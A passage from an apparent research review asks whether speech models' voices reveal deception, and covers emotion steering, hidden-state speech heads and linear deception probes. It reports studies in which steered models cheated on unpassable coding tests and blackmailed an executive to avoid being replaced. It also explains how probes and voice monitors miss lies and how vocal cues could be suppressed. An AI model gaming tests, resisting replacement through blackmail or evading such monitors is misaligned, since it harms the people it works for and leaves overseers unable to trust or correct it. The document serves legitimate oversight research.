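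The other is timing. If a text model reasons for longer before lying, the caller waits longer, and an ordinary transcript doesn't record this. The pause could therefore be a clue even in a cascade. But it would come from the text model's computation rather than the synthesiser's delivery, so an overseer could get the same information from timestamps on the text.

### When hidden states reach the voice

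If the speech head also receives hidden states H, the audio can depend on M in ways that the text doesn't capture. The quantity I(M;A|T) can then be greater than zero, up to a limit:

I(M;A|T) ≤ I(M;H|T)

This assumes that the speech head has no other source of information about M. The hidden states set an upper limit on what the voice can reveal, but it may reveal far less. The voice adds information about lying only if the states that reach the speech head differ between lies and honest statements with the same text, the head responds to that difference, and the response remains in the sound. This is the closest a speech model comes to the leakage hypothesis, though the signal would come through a connection within the network rather than from a speaker's nervousness.

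Even a real effect might be of little use. Suppose that 6.2% of the statements with a given text are lies, and that the voice sounds tense in 30% of the lies and 20% of the truths. If a statement sounded tense, the probability that it was a lie would rise from 6.2% to 9.0%. On average, checking for tension would give about 0.002 bits of information, compared with the 0.34 bits needed to remove all uncertainty about M.

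Models that pass on hidden states do so in different ways. In Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, a project led by Meta researchers, the Talker's input at each step is a simple sum:

u = e + φ(H)

Here e represents the text token and φ converts the hidden states into a form the Talker can use. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model whose Talker combines the Thinker's states with earlier audio codes. This Talker has no separate text input, so even the words reach it through the hidden states.

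Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, tried to make better use of this connection. They describe a "semantic understanding–acoustic realization gap": speech models may understand a conversation well and still answer in a flat or unsuitable voice. Their model, SASLM, combines the Thinker of a small Qwen2.5-Omni model with a speech head taken from an existing synthesiser. For each text token, it works as follows:

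1. The language model computes a hidden state h.
2. A small network compresses h into a shorter description z, which Wang and colleagues call "expressive intent". A penalty during training limits how much information z can carry. This should leave room for emphasis and emotion but not for a second copy of the word.
3. The model uses z to adjust e, the numbers that represent the word itself: f = (1 + γ(z)) × (e − μ)/σ + δ(z). The fraction puts e on a standard scale, and the learned functions γ and δ stretch and shift the result.
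4. The speech head generates audio from f, using features of the caller's voice as well.

SASLM receives no emotion labels for its replies. During training, z keeps information that helps the speech head reproduce recordings of expressive speech. It would keep information about lying only if that helped predict how the speakers sounded. A recording of an actor playing a nervous liar might teach the model to link a character's lie with a shaky voice. But that link might not apply when the model itself says something it represents as false, because its internal state could be quite different.

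Wang and colleagues used probes to identify the emotion at each stage. The probes were correct 18.1% of the time from e, 41.4% from h and 64.5% from z. Guessing would be correct about 14% of the time if the seven emotions in the test dialogues were equally common. The compression therefore made emotion easier for the probes to identify.

The jump from 18.1% to 41.4% doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything beyond the transcript. A single word carries little information about emotion, while a hidden state also reflects the earlier words and the caller's question. Someone who read the whole conversation might identify the emotion just as well. To show that I(M;A|T) is above zero, a study would have to hold the whole text constant. This study didn't do that, and it measured emotion instead of deception.

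Connecting hidden states to the voice can also make speech less accurate. When Wang and colleagues added h directly to e, the word error rate, which measures how much the spoken words differ from the text, rose from 3.61% to 8.29%. An AI judge's rating of overall quality barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.20 out of 5. With the compressed z, the error rate was 4.74% and the rating was 4.31. Adding h directly might therefore give an overseer many more garbled words to investigate, whether or not it revealed any lies.

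### Would training the voice to match its intent help?

After this initial training, Wang and colleagues trained SASLM to bring its delivery closer to the intended expression. The model produced several spoken versions of each reply, scored them for emotion, prosody and naturalness, and checked that the words were intelligible. It compared each score with the score of a plain reading by a synthesiser that ignored the conversation. Training then made the model more likely to produce the versions that scored higher than the plain reading and less likely to produce the others. The overall rating rose only from 4.31 to 4.33, or to 4.38 when a model with ten times as many parameters did the scoring.

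This might help lie detection, because a voice that follows the model's internal state more closely should reveal more about it. An earlier stage of training adjusts the language model's last layer so that the hidden states become more useful for producing speech, which could also make it easier for a representation of falsehood to affect the voice.

The scoring stage probably weakens any vocal sign of deception. Suppose the model generates four versions of the sentence about the card while representing it as false, and one of them wavers slightly. A waver doesn't suit a reassuring announcement, so the judge is likely to give that version a lower score, and training will make wavering rarer. Versions score higher when the voice creates the intended impression, which in deception is sincerity. Ekman and Friesen thought that people learn to control their faces through this sort of feedback.

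Training might not erase the waver completely. If the training conversations contained no lies, the judge would have no waver to penalise directly, though general practice at sounding appropriate might still smooth it away. To strengthen the signal, a developer would have to reward the voice for matching what the model represents as true, and would need an independent way to find out what that is. Wang and colleagues didn't test either possibility, but they warn that more expressive voices could be more persuasive and increase the risks of emotional manipulation and deceptive audio.

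### Text-like layers inside a speech model

A model that handles speech directly might still convert it into something like text internally. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) presents evidence of this in models trained on sequences that switch between written words and speech tokens, sometimes within a sentence.

They applied the logit lens to every layer. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, layers 0 to 2 mostly favored speech tokens, layers 2 to 25 favored text tokens, and layers 26 to 28 favored speech tokens again. The text tokens often matched the word in the input audio, even though nobody had trained the model to transcribe speech.

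The researchers then measured how often they could recover the current word from the activations. They used the logit lens, a comparison with the model's own representations of written words, and a trained probe:

| Method | Synthetic prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Comparison with written words | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Trained probe | 87.7% | 89.4% |

This measure is generous because it counts a word as recovered if it appears among the ten best candidates at any point during the word and in any layer. Still, random words of similar frequency scored much lower. The effect also depended on how the model was trained. With the logit lens, the researchers recovered 48.75% of words from a version they had trained from a text model using mixed sequences. That fell to 3.75% without the mixed sequences and 2.19% without starting from the text model.

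The middle layers also contained predictions of what would come next. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" could be read from these layers although nobody had said it. This suggests some methods for reading text models could also work on speech models of this kind, at least for factual content.

The model could still keep information about tone in its middle layers. A cascade passes only text from one program to the next, but here the readable word is only one part of a large set of activations, and the rest could include pitch or emotion. The logit lens wouldn't show them, because it translates activations only into entries in the model's vocabulary. Sternberg and colleagues left the effect on acoustic abilities for future work, and they caution that reading a word from the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. They also studied speech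 the model received as input, and the layers might behave differently when it generates a reply.

### Innocent causes of mismatch

An overseer who compares words with voices will find many mismatches that have nothing to do with lying. Wang and colleagues' results give an idea of how many. They tested several systems on emotional conversations, and used automatic tools to measure how often the spoken words differed from the text and how often the emotion of the voice matched that of the reply:

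| System | Word error rate | Emotion matched |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (commercial) | 1.12% | 42.95% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 2.76% | 25.03% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.75% | 23.10% |
| SASLM | 4.56% | 35.61% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 8.88% | 23.84% |
| EMOVA-7B | 10.09% | 30.58% |

All six systems matched the emotion less than half of the time. Some of the mismatches are surely errors by the tool that classified the emotions, but a monitor would have to rely on a similar tool. A monitor that treated every such mismatch as a warning would flag most replies from each system.

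Word errors also matter, because a misread digit in a confirmation code could do a caller as much harm as a lie. If errors occurred independently at Qwen3-Omni's rate of 2.76%, about 43% of 20-word replies would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, and the speech recogniser that checks the audio also makes mistakes. The Qwen team lists skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers among the typical faults of streaming speech. It attributes them to text and speech tokens arriving at different rates, and Qwen3.5-Omni adjusts how it interleaves the two to reduce the problem.

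A safety filter can produce a text-audio mismatch while working properly. If the filter removes a false promise from the Thinker's text, the Talker speaks the corrected version. An overseer who compares the audio with the original text will find a difference, even though the caller never heard the false promise.

Flat delivery often comes from the training data. To keep the sound consistent, Ao and colleagues used a synthesiser to regenerate all the speech in their dataset in one voice. A model that learns from such recordings has few examples of how a person's delivery changes with the subject, so it may announce a refund and a declined loan in much the same tone.

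Style prompts also cause mismatches. Qwen3-Omni lets developers give the Thinker and the Talker separate instructions, so a developer could ask the Thinker for brief, factual answers and the Talker for a cheerful voice. A customer might then hear about fraud on their account in a cheerful voice. That mismatch comes from the company's settings and isn't evidence of whether the agent is lying.

Role-play deliberately separates the voice from the speaker's state. If a user asks for a frightened smuggler who insists that his suitcase is empty, the model should sound like a liar, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Acting also shaped JoyAI-Talker's ordinary voice. JD.com collected expressive speech from films, television and other media, then used voice conversion to make it sound like the assistant while keeping the original delivery. A hesitation in that voice may therefore come from an actor's performance.

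Developers may also time speech to avoid silence during a call. Ao and colleagues' system makes a short remark about the caller's request before its main reasoning starts, then gives progress updates while the reasoning continues. It adds another update if a gap appears and cancels any waiting updates if the reasoning finishes early. Someone listening for pauses as a sign of deception would therefore hear very little of the model's reasoning time as silence.

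Many of these causes would only add noise, but some could make a useless cue look valid. When asked about a rare medicine, a model may be more likely both to invent an answer and to stumble over the name. Stumbles would then correlate with false statements across a large set of calls, even if the speech head received only text. A fair comparison would use the same drug name in true and false statements.

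## Experiments that change a model's internal state

A speech model's voice can reveal a lie only if the voice changes when the model's hidden states change. Researchers can test whether it does by altering those states directly while keeping the words the same. The experiments below did this with emotions, not lies. Another experiment, on a text model, tested whether an emotion-like state can cause misconduct without showing in what the model writes.

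### How steering works

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates a reply. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) describes steering as a way to control behavior, style or tone without retraining, and notes that few such methods exist for speech.

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. For sadness, researchers run sad and neutral recordings through the model, save the activations h at one layer, and compute:

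v = mean(h | sad) − mean(h | neutral)

If the two sets of recordings have the same speakers and sentences, those features cancel out, and v mostly reflects the difference in emotion. The researchers then add v to the activations as the model speaks:

h′ = h + α × r × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, keeps only its direction. The typical size of the activations at that layer is r, and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as large as a typical activation. A negative α pushes the model away from sadness.

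A probe may read information that the model never uses, as Peng and Nuchged found with tone of voice. Steering can test whether the model uses it. If steering changes the output, the output must depend on the part of the state that changed. But the artificial change may be much larger than any that happens inside the model on its own, so a successful experiment shows only that a state can affect the output.

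### Pushing Moshi towards an emotion

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered Moshi, which generates its words and voice together. The steering directions came from acted recordings by ten speakers, with 800 clips for each of five categories: angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral. Kuli wrote each recording into Moshi's output, so that the model processed it as its own speech, and saved the activations near the end.

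Probes could read the emotion from these activations. On speakers it had not trained on, the best probe chose the right one of five categories 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

For the main test, Kuli made Moshi say 720 emotionally neutral sentences, so that only the delivery could vary. The steering acted on three of the model's 32 layers at every step, with pushes of about 30%, 22% and 7% of the typical activation size. An automatic classifier then estimated the probability of each emotion from the sound:

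| Direction added | Target emotion before | Target emotion after | Real recordings | Strongest rival emotion | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 24.3% |
| Sad | 0.035 | 0.650 | 0.448 | Happy, 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Happy | 0.163 | 0.481 | 0.633 | Surprised, 0.276 | 61.8% |
| Angry | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.717 | Happy, 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Surprised | 0.004 | 0.136 | 0.458 | Happy, 0.463 | 71.5% |

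Steering towards sadness worked well. Steering towards anger or surprise also changed the voice, but the classifier was more likely to label it as happy than as the intended emotion.

The steered sad speech scored higher than real sad speech, but the comparison is uneven. The classifier tends to label silence as sad, so Kuli excluded generated clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voice but did not apply this filter to the reference recordings. Another set of sad recordings, filtered the same way as the generated clips, averaged 0.720.

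Any strong disturbance might make a voice sound odd, so Kuli also added four random directions of the same size. The probability of a neutral voice was 0.60 without steering, 0.53 to 0.60 with the random directions, and 0.01 to 0.13 with the emotion directions, so the change in delivery depended on which direction Kuli added.

This is good evidence that Moshi's internal state can affect how a fixed sentence sounds. The SASLM study could not show this because it did not hold the words constant. But Kuli's directions came from recordings of emotional speech, so they may represent little more than how such speech sounds. A model that represents its own statement as false might not activate them.

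### Why anger sounded happy

The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar, while sadness was much more distinct. Kuli compared them using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two versions of the anger direction, each built from a different half of the speakers, had a cosine of 0.65. Anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60.

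Kuli then removed half of the component that the directions shared. On a smaller set of 240 sentences, the classifier's score for anger rose from 0.184 to 0.288, and its score for happiness fell from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing the whole component reduced the anger score to 0.016. Much of what made the voice sound angry seems to have been a general liveliness that anger shares with happiness. An overseer who heard Moshi's voice become livelier would have trouble telling which internal state had changed.

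Moshi's audio output also removes some of the emotion from speech. When Kuli passed real recordings through it, the happy ones kept 85% of their happiness score, but the angry ones kept only 40% of their anger score. Most of the lost anger score went to "neutral". An internal state could therefore affect the model's choice of sound and still be hard to hear.

### Garbled words without a lie

Steering made the speech harder to understand, raising the word error rate from 24.3% to between 32% and 72%, depending on the emotion. The rate was high even without steering, partly because Kuli used a compressed version of Moshi that fits on a laptop's graphics card. The compressed version might also represent emotion differently from the full model.

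In a second test, Moshi generated its own replies to emotional recordings. Kuli measured text-audio mismatch directly by comparing the audio of each reply with the text Moshi generated alongside it. The words differed by 10.7% without steering and by 13.5% to 35.6% with it. Some of these differences are surely speech recognition errors, and none of them indicates deception, because the test involved no lies.

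A disturbance inside the model can make text-audio mismatches more common, so an unusual number of them might be worth investigating. But in these experiments, happiness nearly doubled the rate of mismatches, and surprise more than tripled it. An overseer would not be able to tell from the mismatches what kind of disturbance had occurred, let alone whether the model was deceiving anyone.

Kuli tested only one model and used no human listeners. The emotion scores from the conversations are also less reliable than those from the fixed sentences, because 58% to 71% of the replies contained too little speech to score.

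### Making a voice disagree with its words

Text-to-speech systems are a second way to test whether internal states can change delivery. They read out whatever text they receive, so testing them doesn't establish whether the same happens in a model that also decides what to say.

In *CoCoEmo*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language module turns text into codes for speech and an acoustic module turns the codes into sound. To find out where the emotion came from, they gave one module an emotional recording and the other a neutral one.

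Delivery varied more with the emotion when the language module received the emotional recording than when the acoustic module did. Agreement between the loudness patterns for different emotions was 0.31 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pitch also varied more with the emotion when the language module received the recording. The acoustic module seems mostly to carry out a delivery that the language module has already determined.

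The researchers therefore steered the language module. They built each steering direction from emotional and neutral recordings of the same speaker, using the same words where possible. They then had the systems read lines whose words suggested one emotion in a voice meant to express a very different one.

Steering raised the classifier's average probability for the intended emotion from 0.197 to 0.504 with CosyVoice2 and from 0.318 to 0.681 with IndexTTS2. The speech stayed intelligible. The word error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.7% for CosyVoice2 and rose from 5.1% to 6.6% for IndexTTS2. Steering therefore does not always cause the trouble with words that Moshi had.

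Developers can also create a strong mismatch between words and tone with ordinary controls, without steering. A written instruction raised the CosyVoice2 score to 0.436, and the emotion setting built into IndexTTS2 raised its score to 0.667. Hearing a mismatch is therefore poor evidence that the voice reveals a hidden state. Wang and colleagues asked human listeners to rate how natural the speech sounded, but not whether they heard the intended emotion.

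Human listeners judged the emotion in the generated speech in Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study's autoencoder had 4,096 features for IndexTTS2's language module, and at most 32 could be active for each speech code.

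The researchers looked for features that were active more often in emotional speech than in neutral speech with the same text and speaker. For anger, the best six features were active in every angry example and in none of the matching neutral ones. The team then added a fixed amount, α, to the six best features for an emotion:

h′ ≈ h + α × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)

Each d is the direction that corresponds to one feature. A positive α adds the emotion, and a negative α suppresses it.

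Twenty people rated the results on a scale from 0 to 5. The chosen features scored 3.22 for conveying the right emotion, compared with 3.10 for ordinary mean-difference steering and 1.82 for six random features. The small lead over ordinary steering could easily be chance, but the lead over random features is large, which suggests that changing activations can produce emotions that people hear.

One feature on its own raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice slightly louder, with no clear change in duration. The arousal mechanism would need such a feature to work in a machine, but it would also need lying to activate that feature, which the study gives no reason to expect.

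Du and colleagues also used the same features to suppress emotion, making emotional speech more neutral without altering the text. For anger, the similarity to neutral speech reached 0.939, compared with 0.841 when they changed random features. For sadness, changing random features worked almost as well (0.939 against 0.941), so that result doesn't show much about the chosen features. Still, a developer who found a vocal sign of deception might be able to remove it without removing the deception.

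### Does a state behind misconduct have to show?

Leakage would be more useful if the states that lead a model to misbehave also affected how it expressed itself. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they always do. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's text model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call its emotion-like patterns "functional emotions" because the patterns influence behavior, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

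To find directions for 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about each one without naming it. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were also prominent in neutral text. The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" direction was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg in an otherwise identical message.

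The researchers then gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Cheating rose from about 5% when they steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% when they steered towards it at the same strength. Because the 5% was measured while steering away from desperation, the effect of adding desperation alone is smaller than the difference between these rates. Cheating fell from about 65% when they steered away from "calm" to about 10% when they steered towards it, again at a strength of 0.1.

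They also tested an early version of the model in a fictional company. Acting as an email assistant, it learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often it blackmailed him, and how often it cheated on a task that required an impossibly fast way to add up a list of numbers:

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Cheated on the list task | Blackmailed the executive |
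|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Steering the model toward less "calm" or more "desperate" made it cheat every time on the list task, but the transcripts differed greatly in tone. In the example with less "calm", the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. In the example with more "desperate", it worked through the problem with no clear sign of emotion.

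That one example shows that text need not reveal a state that makes misconduct more likely, but it doesn't show that such states usually stay hidden. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards "desperate" made the model's private reasoning frantic. *Breaking Bad* (2026) also found a visible trace in the writing of another text model, Qwen3.6-27B, after steering it along a direction for a task that is going badly. Cheating on one task rose from 41% to 75% and then 87% as the steering grew stronger. At the strongest setting, the model also wrote more about frustration and failure.

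The cheating was visible in the composed Claude transcript, although the emotion was not. Claude explained that most of the tests used regularly spaced numbers, which a formula could add up quickly. Someone who read the reasoning or the code could have found the problem without knowing about the desperation. The example is therefore evidence about concealed emotion, but only weak evidence about deception.

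A speech model might still sound tense while saying composed words, provided that its speech head received more than the text.

Steering the model away from "nervous" made it blackmail more often, and its reasoning became more confident, with few moral reservations. This is the most awkward result for a voice-based detector, because if a speech model behaved the same way, an overseer listening for a nervous voice would be less suspicious just when the model was more likely to blackmail. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but steering towards "loving" made it encourage the belief. The encouraging reply is not necessarily deceptive, since the model may not have represented it as false, but a warm voice would match its words, leaving no mismatch to detect.

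### Looking for emotion that the model does not express

Sofroniew and colleagues found little evidence that an emotional state persists in a model's activations while the model expresses something else. Their emotion directions mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the words the model was processing or about to write. This is a problem for the leakage hypothesis because if a model prepares a calm lie, the active emotion representation may also be calm, and a voice that followed it would fit the words.

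The researchers also trained a probe on dialogues that separated a character's emotion from what the character said. The probe identified the emotion 76.0% of the time when the character hid it and 38.6% of the time when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for random guessing among the 15 possible emotions.

The researchers distrusted these promising numbers because the probe barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The scenarios also stated the hidden emotion before each dialogue began, so the probe may have picked up information from that text.

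The researchers got a clearer result with a different set of directions, derived from dialogues in which characters felt one emotion and displayed another. In one, an employee who desperately needs a promotion calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got it will do well. The resulting "emotion deflection" vectors were active when a situation implied an emotion that the speaker did not express. They did not represent the hidden emotion itself. Steering with the deflection vector for sadness made a grieving character say he was fine.

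While the model drafted its blackmail email in measured, professional language, the direction for deflected anger became active and activation along the ordinary anger direction stayed fairly weak. This is close to a mismatch between the model's internal emotional state and its output, since the activations reflected anger that the text did not express.

However, steering with the deflection directions had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed. The directions seem to track how the model handles an emotion it doesn't express, rather than a hidden anger that drives the misconduct. The anger deflection direction also became active when users insulted the model and it replied calmly, which is what most people would want from a customer service agent. Some very friendly messages also activated the deflection directions, and the researchers could not explain why.

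Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), warns that training models to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the models to mask them. The company suggests monitoring the emotion directions as an early warning. An overseer might therefore learn more about a speech model by reading its activations than by listening to its voice.

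### From emotion to deception

Leakage requires deception to produce a distinctive emotion-like state, and that state to change the voice. The speech experiments support the second link, at least for large artificial changes to the internal state. The Claude experiments don't establish the first, because they tested the opposite direction. The researchers added desperation and saw more misconduct, but didn't test whether deception produces such a state.

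The Claude study has some evidence from runs without steering. On the list task, the "desperate" direction became more active as the model's attempts failed and it considered a shortcut, then less active once the shortcut passed the tests. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, the direction was more active on the versions that produced more blackmail. But this difference was already present before the model replied, when all runs of the same version had the same activations. At that stage, the direction reflected the pressure of the situation and could not distinguish runs that would end in blackmail from runs that would not.

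The model's internal state of desperation was also active during honest behavior. In one coding session, it rose when the model detected how much of its token budget it had used. In another conversation, it was very active while the model urged a suicidal user to call for help. A voice that faithfully expressed this state would sound desperate in both cases, even though neither involved deception.

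A direction built from dishonest behavior would be more relevant than one built from emotion. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) looked for such a direction in text agents' activations before the agents decided what to do. Without steering, half of the test runs were honest. That share rose as steering with the direction was strengthened, up to a strength of 2.0. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but also produced more invalid runs.

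Even this direction may not represent deception, because the researchers labelled the runs by what the agents did, not what they intended. They caution that the signal predicts behavior but does not directly show intent to deceive. It might partly reflect features of a situation that make dishonesty likely, just as "desperate" reflected pressure.

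## Reading deception from a model's activations

An overseer who can read a speech model's activations can look for signs of deception there, even if the model's voice doesn't reveal any. Researchers have trained many probes to detect deception in text models, with results ranging from almost perfect on the lies tested to worse than guessing.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Most deception probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a popular recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

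1. Tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive person.
2. After each instruction, insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
3. Save the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. The probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false, so it has to learn from the effect of the instruction.
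4. Find the weights that best separate the activations under the two instructions.

The probe's score for a set of activations h is:

s = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of log(1 + e<sup>−ys</sup>), where y is 1 for deceptive examples and −1 for honest ones. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. A deceptive example adds 0.13 to the total if it scores 2, but 2.13 if it scores −2.

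A real model has thousands of activations per token at each layer, but this example uses two. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1. A token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the other two tokens in the reply score 0.8 and 2.0, the reply's average score is 1.43.

Suppose that three lies score 1.43, 1.1 and 0.2, and three truths score 0.6, −0.3 and −0.9. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and a truth, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it flags a reply. A threshold of 0.7 would catch two of the three lies, and a threshold of 1.2 would catch only one. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor monitor.

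### A strong result and a correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on lies quite unlike the training examples, such as a model concealing insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. The strongest human cue in *Cues to deception*, discussed earlier, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported detecting at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2% of lies.

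If 6.2% of statements were lies, as in the earlier example of agents that falsely announced success, about five out of six flagged statements would be lies. However, the 1% false-alarm rate is for ordinary replies to everyday requests. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this kind often flag harmless fiction and role-play, so the rate in real use could be much higher.

Cooney and colleagues also tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions after being told to be honest or to lie. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, so the early success doesn't seem to depend on the models being weak, at least when someone tells them to lie.

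### Different kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what makes a probe good. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for 2.7%. The results on Llama 3.3 70B were similar.

They then tested probes on ten collections of lies and honest replies. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so an overseer should expect a lower score.

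The original probe did well (0.984) when a model was instructed to convince the user of something false about itself. It did worse than guessing (0.374) when a model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised that score to 0.697. On deliberate underperformance in tests, a probe using the original instructions scored only 0.518 with Gemma, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported more than 0.96 for this kind of deception, so a good result on one model may not be a reliable guide to results on another.

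The models' activations usually contained enough information for a probe to detect deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of a collection and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten collections. Such probes help an overseer who already has labelled examples of the lies they want to catch.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar pattern in Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives the AUROC of a simple linear probe at two depths, and of another probe trained on the same kind of lie that it was tested on:

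| What the model lies about | A fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probe in the last column read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but the gap is large. More complex probes didn't solve the problem.

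An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous is much like politely refusing to help, which may be why the probe scored the denials as honest. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, but an overseer would need known lies to know to reverse them. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in this part of the benchmark.

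*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It proposes that models contain several directions related to truth, some of which apply to almost any subject and some to only one. A probe that learned a narrow direction would do well on lies like those it was trained on and fail on others.

### Dishonesty or obedience

A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies dishonesty in its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight earlier probes on the models' answers.

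On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so the probe could have been responding to the instruction. When both the true and false answers followed the same instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

Another test pitted truth against obedience to instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One inserted reply was "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and the other was "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The same probe scored 0.170, so it usually treated the wrong answer that followed the rule as the more truthful one. The other earlier probes also scored below 0.4, except one that its designers had deliberately reversed.

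von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. It scored 0.976 on the characters' answers when the instruction was the same for true and false ones. It also scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which is less impressive because they had designed the training with that problem in mind. They expect that other misleading patterns remain.

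Someone who asks a model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived by its answers. The researchers count those answers as lies only because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The problem still matters for a bank's voice agent, which works under instructions on every call, because an overseer would want to know whether a probe had detected a false statement or just an agent disobeying its instructions.

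### When the truth seems to disappear

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to deceive if deception earns a reward. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.376 after reinforcement learning that didn't target the probe. This could mean that the models had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

Jayabahu shows that a low score can have another cause. In a simple game, the system prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the correct number and tell a rival the other one. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't just learn which letter means 1.

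After reinforcement learning, Gemma 2 9B deceived the rival on every test trial. Jayabahu then trained probes to read the secret number from the model's final layer. Probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

The possible trials explain the difference:

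| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the last two columns are identical, so the training examples can't show whether a probe has learned the truth or the expected answer. With rivals, the columns are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the secret number and the expected answer must add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for the secret number is therefore the same result as 0.994 for the expected answer. The truth was still readable, but the probe had learned to read the expected answer instead.

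Checking a probe on more honest examples wouldn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were right on every ally trial in the test data, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

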